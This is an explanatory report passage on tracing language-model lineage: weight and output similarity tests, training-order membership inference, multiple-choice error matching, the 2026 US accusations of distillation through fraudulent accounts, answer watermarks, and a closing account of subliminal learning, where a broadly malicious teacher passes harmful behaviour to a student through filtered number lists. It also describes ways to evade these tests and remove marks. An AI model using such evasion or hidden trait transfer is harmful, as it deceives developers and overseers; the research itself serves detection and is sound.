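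The kit's first stage compares the two models' configuration files before loading any weights, and Cisco writes that this stage can confidently classify two models with identical specifications as related. But matching files are only grounds for suspicion, as with Rakuten AI 3.0, so in a dispute an investigator should also compare the weights.

Sources also define "related" differently. *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security* (Underhill, 2026) lists distillation among the relations that Cisco counts as derivation. Thakur and Khoury count a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher if it began from random weights. A ministry could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same distilled model, each correct under the definition used.

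### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, half a year before the Korean dispute, an anonymous group called HonestAGI used similar methods to claim that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied this and said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model.

HonestAGI had measured how widely the weights vary in certain matrices of each layer. This gives one number per matrix, and the numbers form a curve when plotted from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927. Calculating a correlation already involves subtracting the mean, so that step would not have exposed a problem here. But two curves that both rise from the first layer to the last will have a high correlation even if they have nothing else in common. Sionic AI found this kind of trend in Solar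 Open and GLM-4.5-Air, whose LayerNorm multipliers tend to grow in the deeper layers.

Shuffling can't show what score to expect by chance on this measure either, because reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change the spread of its values. Every shuffle would give 0.927 again. For the same reason, a thief can't hide a copy by renumbering the units. The only way to interpret 0.927 is to compute the same figure for many pairs of models known to be independent and see how often it comes out as high.

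### Which model came first

None of these similarity tests shows which of two related models is the parent. That hardly mattered in the cases above, because GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen were already public when the accused companies presented their models. It is less obvious which model came first when two companies release related models in the same week.

Ogawa and colleagues look for direction in what each model has learned. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and its own derivatives inherit most of that improvement. Suppose a company fine-tunes model A on summaries to make B, then fine-tunes B on translations to make C. An investigator who wants to find C's parent measures how much better C predicts each set of examples than each candidate does. The candidate's score is the largest gain, minus either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger.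 With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| Comparison | Summaries | Translations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B to C (true parent) | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| From A to C (grandparent) | +0.7 | +0.9 | 0.2 |
| From C to B (wrong direction) | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

B is chosen because exactly one task separates it from C. A program then picks the family tree with the highest total score. The method's accuracy dropped from the 74 per cent reported earlier to 56 per cent with other examples from the same sources, which are usually the best an outsider could get.

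Finding the links is much easier with access to the weights. In the same experiments, the researchers linked every parent to its child by measuring the distance between their weights, but this didn't show which model was the parent. An older method they describe, MoTHer, adds a guess at which is the parent, based on how common extreme values are among the weights.

| Test | Trials | Errors | Merging, pruning and changes of architecture |
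|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models | None | The second test can find shared parts in models of different sizes |
| Thakur and Khoury | 97 pairs of small networks; 10 public models compared with Llama 2 | None | Merging gives a partial score; pruning of 70 per cent leaves a score of at least 0.855; different depth or width rules the test out |
| Cisco | 111 pairs | 4 missed derivatives | Handles merged adapters; fails after drastic shrinking or a rebuilt vocabulary |
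| Ogawa and colleagues | 25 family trees of 7 or 9 models | Wrong parent in 26 per cent of cases, or 44 per cent without the training examples | Covers fine-tuning only; a merged model has two parents and does not fit a tree |

A dated record is better evidence of which model was copied than any of these methods. A developer that signs its checkpoints and enters them in a public log during training can later prove that it had the weights before the other model appeared.

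### What a public check should require

Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, credits the quick end of the dispute to an apology and technical verification. But the verification was a briefing that Upstage organised, using material it selected. This was better than silence, but a company with something to hide could have held a similar briefing. A ministry that pays for models trained from scratch should have a verification procedure ready before anyone makes an accusation.

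The investigator should choose the weights to compare, the similarity measure and the threshold before seeing any results. Sionic AI's second analysis compared each of 47 layers in one model with each of 47 in the other, or 2,209 pairs. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 22 of those pairs by chance. An accuser who chooses layers and measures after seeing the results will therefore nearly always find some that appear to show copying.

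The procedure should also require control models, including at least one known derivative of the suspected parent and as many independently trained models as possible. The derivative shows what a real match looks like, and the independent models show how much similarity to expect by chance. Sionic AI's second analysis used INTELLECT-3 as the derivative and Phi as an independent model, at almost no cost, because anyone can download them.

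The developer is responsible for keeping its training logs and a series of checkpoints. Even the first entry in a log can indicate whether the model began with copied weights. An untrained model gives each of Solar Open's 196,000 vocabulary entries about the same probability, so its cross-entropy loss starts near the natural logarithm of 196,000, or 12.2. A model with copied weights and its parent's tokenizer would start far lower. If the copier had replaced the tokenizer, the loss might also start high, but it would probably fall much faster than in a model trained from scratch.

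Anyone can type a false log, so the checkpoints are stronger evidence. An independent laboratory can test whether an early checkpoint already resembles the suspected parent. It can also restart training from one checkpoint, with the same data, and check whether the result is close to the next one. A forger would have to produce a series of weights that pass both tests, which could cost nearly as much as honest training. Twenty checkpoints of a model the size of Solar Open take up about four terabytes at two bytes per weight. Repeating part of the training also requires the training program's internal state, which is several times larger.

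The developer has to save these records during training, because nobody can recreate them afterwards. For a state project, the ministry can make this a condition of funding and require the developer to register a hash of each checkpoint on the day it is made. The checkpoints can stay secret unless someone raises a serious doubt. The records cover one training run by a company that asked for public money, and they contain nothing about the people who later use the model.

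## A test that recognises a model by its answers

An outsider who suspects that a closed-weight model such as Composer 2 is a derivative can only send it text and study the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this situation that puts an exact limit on the risk of a false match. The Stanford group includes three of the researchers who developed the shuffling test for weights.

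The paper uses two invented people to describe the problem. Alice trains a model and publishes its weights. Bob sells access to a model that Alice suspects he made from hers. She has her own training records but cannot see his weights, so she has to use his model's output to show that it was derived from hers.

### The trace that training order leaves

A language model learns from its training examples in small batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gives those examples a higher probability. Later batches change the weights in other ways and slowly undo part of this increase. At the end of training, recent examples therefore keep slightly more of the increase than old ones.

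A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and written over, with traces of the older writing still visible. Similarly, if Bob fine-tunes Alice's model, the result keeps faint traces of the order in which she trained it on her data.

To look for it, Alice draws a random sample of her training examples and notes when each one appeared in training. She then obtains the probability that Bob's model gives to each example. Some texts are easier to predict than others whatever a model has trained on, so she also uses a reference model that she knows to be independent of her training run. For each example *xᵢ* she computes

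*sᵢ* = log *B*(*xᵢ*) − log *R*(*xᵢ*)

where *B* is the probability under Bob's model and *R* the probability under the reference model. Finally, she ranks the examples by *sᵢ* and by their place in training, and calculates how well the two rankings agree. This rank correlation is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for unrelated rankings.

### Why a random order gives a valid p-value

Suppose Alice trained on only five documents, in random order, and Bob's model ranks them in exactly that order, with the last document on top. If Bob's model has no connection with her training run, all 120 possible orders were equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 120, or about 0.008. This is the p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the two models are unrelated.

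With more documents, Alice can shuffle her list of training positions *m* times and count the number of shuffles, *k*, that match Bob's ranking at least as well as the true order does. The p-value is then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*)

Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that an independent model is equally likely to produce any of the possible p-values, so it will produce one of 0.01 or less at most one time in a hundred.

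Bob could have trained his own model on exactly the same texts as Alice, and the test would still clear him, because he would have put them in a different order. But this argument holds only if Alice shuffled her data. If she had left the easiest texts until last, many unrelated models might appear to descend from hers. Most developers do shuffle, at least within each phase of training.

For large samples, a formula replaces the shuffling. With *n* examples and a correlation of *r*, the result lies about *r*√*n* standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in any single document, but with 100,000 examples the result is 3.2 standard deviations from zero (p ≈ 0.0008), and with a million it is 10 (p ≈ 10⁻²³). The correlations in the Stanford experiments typically ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, which is why the test needs so much text.

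### Results when Alice can query the model

The researchers tried the test on Pythia and OLMo, two families of open-weight models for which they could reconstruct the order of the training data. They examined more than 40 fine-tuned derivatives of models with 1 to 12 billion weights. For most Pythia derivatives they used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens, and for OLMo at least ten times as many. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Six models trained on neither of the two Pythia orders all gave p-values above 0.1, as expected.

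Three small Pythia derivatives largely escaped detection. All three had become much worse at predicting the kind of text Pythia was trained on, and the researchers conclude that Bob can evade the test only by degrading his model. This is less reassuring for specialised products. Judging by its name, one of the three is a finance model, and its maker may not have cared how well it predicted other kinds of text.

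The trace also survives long further training. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after the stretch that the researchers tested, and 64 million tokens of queries still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. This result is encouraging for cases like Composer 2, because long further training can hide ancestry from a comparison of weights, as Code Llama's low score showed. But OLMo's further training continued the same general pretraining, while Anysphere switched to code and then to large-scale reinforcement learning.

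The test also caught a labelling error in Pythia-2.8B. The version supposedly trained without duplicate documents showed no trace of its documented training order, but matched the ordinary version's order with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A comparison of hashes also found that one version's files were copies of the other's.

The test produces its smallest p-values only with a very good reference model. In one comparison of 20 million tokens, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ when the reference was a sibling of Alice's model, trained on nearly the same data in a different order. With Meta's Llama 3 as the reference it was 0.008, and with no reference it was 0.21, which is no evidence. A large developer often has smaller models that could serve as siblings, but a small laboratory that trained only one model would have to settle for much weaker results.

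Many companies sell only a model's text, not the probabilities behind it. In that case, Alice can give Bob's model the opening of a training example and check whether the next token it produces matches the example. A test on an OLMo model used three million openings of 16 tokens each. One try per opening gave a p-value of 0.00016, and four tries gave 0.0000006.

A typical test would cost an estimated $179 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025. That is a trivial sum, but it covers 56 million separate requests, which any company that monitors its traffic would notice.

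### Results from text alone

If Bob does not let Alice query his model, she may still have text it generated, such as posts from an automated social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this harder case.

The test that needs less computation works because models sometimes repeat phrases from their training data, and repeat recent ones more often. Alice counts how many strings of up to eight tokens in Bob's text also occur in each batch of her training data, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. The table gives the median p-values for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights.

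| Tokens of Bob's text | Alice's model unchanged | After 10% more training | After 43% more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The researchers estimate in their summary that the test needs several hundred thousand tokens, which is optimistic. At 640,000 tokens, the length of several novels, the median p-value was still 0.3 even for an unchanged model.

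The other method needs far less text but more computing. Alice goes back to a checkpoint from late in her training run and repeats the rest of the training several times, with the same data in a new random order each time. If Bob's text came from her model, it should be more probable under the original than under the retrained copies. With toy models of three million weights, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The method stopped working once Bob had fine-tuned on even 1 per cent as much data as Alice used in her run.

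For a realistic trial, the researchers used versions of OLMo 2 whose developers had already repeated the end of training with the data in three different orders. From 640 tokens, about a page of writing, they obtained a median p-value of 0.0014 for the model with seven billion weights. This number deserves caution because they had only two reshuffled copies for comparison. By luck alone, the original would beat both one time in three. The small p-value depends on assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, whose width they had to estimate from two models.

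A reliable version of this method could also be used to monitor people. A developer could check, from a blog alone, whether its pseudonymous author writes with the developer's open-weight model on a private computer. At present, the cost of retraining and the method's weakness against fine-tuning prevent this on any scale. Still, this is the only lineage test that could reveal something about a model's users, who have no part in the dispute between Alice and Bob.

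### Counting matching next tokens

The Stanford test requires Alice's records, so a buyer or regulator cannot run it without her help. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a simpler test that anyone can run. The investigator sends the same short, unfinished sentences to the suspect model and its suspected parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The sentences should have many plausible continuations. "To be or not to" would not help, because almost every model will continue it with "be".

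Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the investigator measures the suspect's agreement with several control models as well. Suppose the suspect agrees with the suspected parent on 50 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with an unrelated control on 40 per cent. The average of the two shares, *q*, is 0.45, and with *T* prompts the gap between them, in standard deviations, is

*z* = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(2*q*(1 − *q*)/*T*) = 0.10 / 0.0222 ≈ 4.5

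A gap that large arises by chance about 3.5 times in a million.

Suppose the investigator has no particular parent in mind and tests 100 candidates. With the usual threshold of 0.05, about five unrelated candidates will pass by chance. If the trials are independent, the probability that at least one passes is over 99 per cent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates.

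| Agreement with candidate | Agreement with control | *z* | p-value for one candidate | p-value corrected for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 4.5 | 0.0000035 | 0.00035 |
| 44% | 40% | 1.8 | 0.035 | 1 (no evidence) |

The larger gap is still significant by a wide margin after the correction. The smaller one would have looked significant if an investigator had reported only the best of the 100 results.

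Nikolić and colleagues use a refinement called the Holm–Bonferroni method. Their program finds the model that agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a control, the program stops. Otherwise, it compares this candidate with every other model. With 100 candidates and ten controls, there are 109 comparisons, and the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/109, or about 0.0005. The threshold is 0.05/108 for the next smallest and rises step by step to 0.05 for the largest. The program names a parent only if the candidate passes every comparison.

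The three researchers tested over 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents that the program identified were correct, and it detected 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives. The researchers achieved the same results with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the candidate models tended to disagree. The controls matter more than the number of prompts. When the researchers chose four controls at random from a varied collection that included medical and coding models, fewer than 10 per cent of the parents that the program identified were correct.

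### Strangers that resemble each other

About 95 per cent of the test's positive results were correct with up to 1,000 prompts, but the share fell as the researchers added more. This is unusual, because more data normally makes a statistical test more accurate. Similarities strong enough to show up in a small sample usually come from shared weights, but a larger sample also reveals weaker similarities between models that merely trained on similar text.

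Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the agreement test to the two 1.4-billion-weight versions of Pythia, which the developers trained separately on nearly the same data. The two agreed on 79.8 per cent of prompts. A true derivative of one of them agreed with its parent on only 77.1 per cent, and ten unrelated control models scored between 49 and 65 per cent. The test therefore classifies the two versions as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

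Multiplying that p-value by 100 still gives 0.001, so correcting for many candidates would not have prevented the error. The correction accounts for chance matches, but this similarity was real and came from shared data instead of shared weights. The example is extreme, because two companies rarely train the same design on nearly the same text, and the prompts also came from that text. But companies use many of the same public web pages, and an accuser without a control model trained on similar data cannot tell how much agreement to expect. The test based on training order correctly found no significant correlation between one version's probabilities and the other's training order.

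### A shortlist instead of a single parent

A program that names one parent is poorly suited to a model with several ancestors. The laptop version of Scribe, for example, descends from full-size Scribe and, before that, from Heron. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a shortlist of possible ancestors instead.

The method starts with a pool of candidate models and measures how far each one's answers are from the suspect's. If the closest candidate is nearer than chance would explain, the method moves it to a shortlist and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate is nearer than chance would explain. It works out what chance would produce by shuffling the distances among the candidates for each prompt, much as Alice shuffles her training positions.

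The researchers collected 455 models from Hugging Face with between 135 million and 3 billion weights. When a pool of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the shortlist contained both in 96 per cent of trials and averaged 2.1 models. The test used 100,000 prompts by default, though 15,000 were enough in some settings.

The word "provable" in the title refers to a guarantee that the shortlist will contain every true ancestor with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The guarantee doesn't limit the chance of including a model that isn't an ancestor, which is what a company facing an accusation would care about. It also holds only in the limit, as the number of prompts grows without bound.

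More seriously, the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates whose answers are closest to the suspect's. It therefore cannot rule out the Pythia error, because an unrelated model trained on the same data can be closer than a real parent. The proof also doesn't cover Heron if full-size Scribe is closer to the laptop version, as one would expect. The trials are better evidence than the theorem, and they show that the method works well on small models with ordinary histories. Even with these models, mistakes were more common in larger pools when the pool held one true parent or none.

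Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", where a high value suggests that a model is original. But a high p-value means only that the test didn't find evidence that the model was derived from another, so a company could raise its score by arranging a test with too few prompts to detect a link.

### Wrong answers that survive a change of prompt

A company that offers a model usually adds hidden instructions and converts each message to a chat format, and it often varies the answers at random. All of this can change the next token without changing the model. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing answers to multiple-choice questions, where the wording of the reply doesn't matter.

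Stemma, their program, looks for shared mistakes, as a teacher who suspects copying in an exam might. Two pupils with the same odd wrong answers are more suspicious than two with the same right ones. From 3,000 questions in MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, the program picks 40 that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong, in ways that an unrelated model does not. It asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options in different positions, and the score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the source's mistake. In one illustration, a fine-tuned Qwen model gave the source's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so for 10.

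The three Oxford researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models with up to 14 billion weights. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs would be wrongly classed as related, Stemma recognised 87.8 per cent of related pairs. In a second trial, the researchers varied the system prompts, gave models roles to play, connected them to retrieved documents and changed how randomly the models chose words. Stemma recognised 93.5 per cent of related pairs in that trial.

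At the same threshold, the next-token test recognised only 19.4 per cent of related pairs in the main trial. Much of this failure came from the format, because in many comparisons the source received plain text and the suspect received chat messages. When both received plain text, the next-token test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, though Stemma recognised more related pairs at the 1 per cent threshold. The simpler next-token test may therefore work well for an investigator who can control the format, but customers of a commercial service usually can't control it.

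### What counts as enough evidence to accuse

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can produce many false accusations, because most models do not descend from a given parent. Suppose Alice screens 1,000 models, of which ten descend from hers. At Stemma's rates she would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others, so more than half of her accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing a claim on a score alone, and recommend considering it alongside licences, documentation and development records. Screening the same models with a threshold of 10⁻⁸, which the order test often reaches, would produce almost no false matches.

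That very small p-value is valid only if Alice is honest. A dishonest Alice could query Bob's model first, sort her documents by the probabilities it gives them, and present the result as her training order. This would produce a strong correlation even if Bob had never used her model. Bob's best defence is to demand proof that the order is older than his model, such as a hash of the order that Alice registered during training. A judge could also ask for the same test on Alice's own published model, which should show a correlation at least as strong as Bob's.

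All of this evidence comes from models small by commercial standards. None of the four groups tested a model with more than 14 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has over a trillion. In the Stanford experiments, larger models retained a clearer trace of their training order, so the order test may improve with size. It is harder to guess how well any of the tests would work after the heavy reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining.

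### An owner who does not cooperate

Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that Bob is not trying to evade the test. A determined Bob could withhold probabilities, limit the number of requests, or send customers who behave like investigators to a different model. Because MMLU is public, he could also train his model to answer its questions differently, though Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions to prevent this. Black-box tests are therefore best at catching people who are careless or don't expect a check. Many commercial cases may be of this kind, including Composer 2 at its launch.

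Alice may be equally unwilling to cooperate. Moonshot could in principle run the order test on Composer 2, but anyone who wanted to confirm the result would need Moonshot's training data in its original training order. Developers keep such data secret because they fear copyright claims and competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. This would let anyone run the test, but with fewer examples.

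An independent laboratory could solve both problems. Alice would give it her training order in confidence. A sales contract or regulator would require Bob to give it access to his model, including the probabilities, without his usual instructions and limits. The laboratory would send the model only Alice's documents and would need no record of what Bob's customers had asked. It could then report the p-value and whether Alice had registered her order before Bob's model appeared.

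## The distillation campaigns named by US agencies in 2026

The tests described so far look for inherited weights, but distillation passes on a model's abilities without copying its weights. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

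### How abilities pass without weights

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. For an article in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. One of them, from November 2024, describes a small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University:

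1. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a closed-weight OpenAI model.
2. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages.
3. They trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight Alibaba model, on these examples.

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

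*L* = −Σ log *P*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*)

where *P* is the probability the student gives to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. If the provider also reveals how probable the teacher found the alternatives to each token, the student can learn more from every answer, but text alone is enough.

All the weights in the finished student come from Qwen. OpenAI's weights never left its servers, so their hashes still match and a custody log shows no transfer. A white-box test would correctly identify Qwen as the parent but would not detect o1's role. A bill of materials could list o1, but only if the student's developer entered it.

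### What the agencies allege

In their public advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and say that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries so that no single provider would see a whole campaign.

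| Company | American models named | Alleged purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12 versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Training R1 and V3 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3 | Since at least mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen's software engineering and customer service | Late 2025 |
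| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and coding in M2 | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Claude models and the GPT-5 series | Coding and multi-step tasks in Step 4 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | By mid-2026 |

Some of these details cannot be right as stated. Three of the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out later. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list, so the agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. One Google image model also appears on it twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These slips suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, but they do not refute the accusation.

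In the passages that name the companies, the agencies give conclusions without the account records or sample queries an outsider would need to check them. They also write that the campaigns were carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

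Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has given more precise figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to TechInformed, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million. SQ Magazine puts DeepSeek's share at just over 150,000. Tom's Hardware reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns.

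DeepSeek's share was less than 1 per cent of the February total. That was still 14 times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers used, so it could have shaped a model's fine-tuning. But the amount is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of DeepSeek's work, unless DeepSeek took far more from other providers or Anthropic missed most of the company's activity.

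### The charge against Moonshot and the replies

The White House had made similar accusations earlier in the year. In an April memo, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In the summer he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train its own models and described a sophisticated system for getting round restrictions on Fable's use, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) mentioned one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

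Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. This could be true even if the company also used Claude's answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, which left time to add Fable's answers to the last stage of training but not to build the whole model on them.

Later reporting makes a complete denial harder to believe. A person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become too difficult to use, and that safeguards against distillation had slowed its development. The report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also quotes a source who blames these safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model. These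 sources are anonymous, but they apparently have inside knowledge of the companies and no obvious reason to support the American account. Other insiders told Reuters that distillation was only one reason for Chinese progress, alongside better engineering, data and model design.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory on 9 September. It called the accusation "baseless", described distillation as common practice and said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry also objected to the regional limits in American providers' terms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose article Broadband Breakfast carried as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious'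 AI Distillation* (2026).

### A lawful practice that contracts restrict

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and developers routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Reuters notes that the practice is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. A customer who ignores these terms uses the same training method as a developer distilling its own model, but breaks a contract. A customer who opens accounts under false names may also commit fraud.

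Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to put companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, if their distillation crossed into theft of intellectual property. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not done so by mid-October.

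The line between ordinary use of a foreign model and organised collection of its output is unclear even to the companies involved. Reuters reports that Chinese developers have asked their own regulator where it lies. American developers are also in an awkward position, because authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

A buyer should therefore not treat distillation as a defect. But a record of the teacher model, and of whether its provider permitted the distillation, would be useful.

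### Whether a finished model reveals its teacher

If the student's developer keeps no such record, an investigator might look for signs of the teacher in the student's answers. A student that gives a rival's name when a user asks what it is doesn't prove distillation, because the web is full of text copied from ChatGPT and Claude, and a model can learn that answer from it.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a more systematic comparison. The researchers gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded each model's 20 most probable next tokens. For each sentence, they scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. Two lists that share 8 tokens contain 32 different ones, so they score 8/32, or 0.25. The researchers then averaged the scores over all the sentences.

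One test used behaviour to rank 33 candidate models by their similarity to each of five students, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The student's documented base ranked first once and second four times. In those four cases, the closest match was a near relative of the base, such as the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. Behaviour therefore mostly indicated the base model's family, and a comparison of weights could have identified the base more precisely.

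The researchers tried to identify the teacher in a separate test. They sent the sentences to DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek had built R1 from, and counted how often 13 smaller models gave the same first token. Eight of the 13 results appear below.

| Model | Trained on R1's answers, according to its documentation | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 85% |
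| InternLM2.5-7B | No | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 79% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 77% |
| Phi-4 | No | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 48% |

The students agreed with DeepSeek-V3 more often than most American models did, but so did Chinese models with no documented link to R1. When the researchers compared the students with all the other models, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers train on much of the same data. In the main experiment, models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for distilled students and their base models.

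This doesn't prove that distillation leaves no trace. Only four of the 13 models were students, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The Llama student also agreed with DeepSeek-V3 10 percentage points more often than the Llama model it started from, as expected if it had learned from R1. But with only one such pair, we can't tell whether R1's answers caused the change or other fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

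### Answers that carry a mark

A provider can improve its chances of detecting distillation by marking its model's answers before anyone collects them. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers do not notice, but a student model trained on many such answers may pick up the preference. The provider can then prompt the student model for text and count how often its tokens fall in the favoured half.

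Suppose 52 per cent of 10,000 tokens in the student's answers come from the favoured half, where chance would give 50 per cent. The result, in standard deviations, is

*z* = (0.52 − 0.50) × √10,000 / 0.5 = 4

A student that had never seen marked text would reach this score about three times in 100,000.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, confirmed that students can inherit such marks, but also showed that a developer who expects a mark can remove it and keep most of what the student learned. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, used a stand-in student to choose the tokens that a real student would be most likely to retain. In their trials on mathematics problems and general conversation, this made the mark easier to detect for the same loss of answer quality. Neither group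 tested a data mixture like that used to train a commercial model, where one teacher's answers may be a tiny part.

A mark is much better evidence than a resemblance, because shared web text would not produce a preference that depends on a secret key. A mark cannot show that the student's developer broke any rule, since the developer might have bought the marked text from someone else or found it online. It also cannot help trace answers that the provider sold before it started marking them.

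A provider could use a different key for each account to find out which customer had leaked the answers. But each key would also mark that customer's emails, essays and anonymous posts, and the provider could trace them back to the account. A single key for all customers would avoid this and still identify the teacher.

### Why the teacher could matter for security

The obvious risk is that a student model copies faults in its teacher's answers. If the teacher writes insecure code, that code appears in the student's training examples, whatever the student's base model is. A developer can look for such faults and remove them.

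Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where this does not work. In *Subliminal Learning*, they instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

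They repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. The teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

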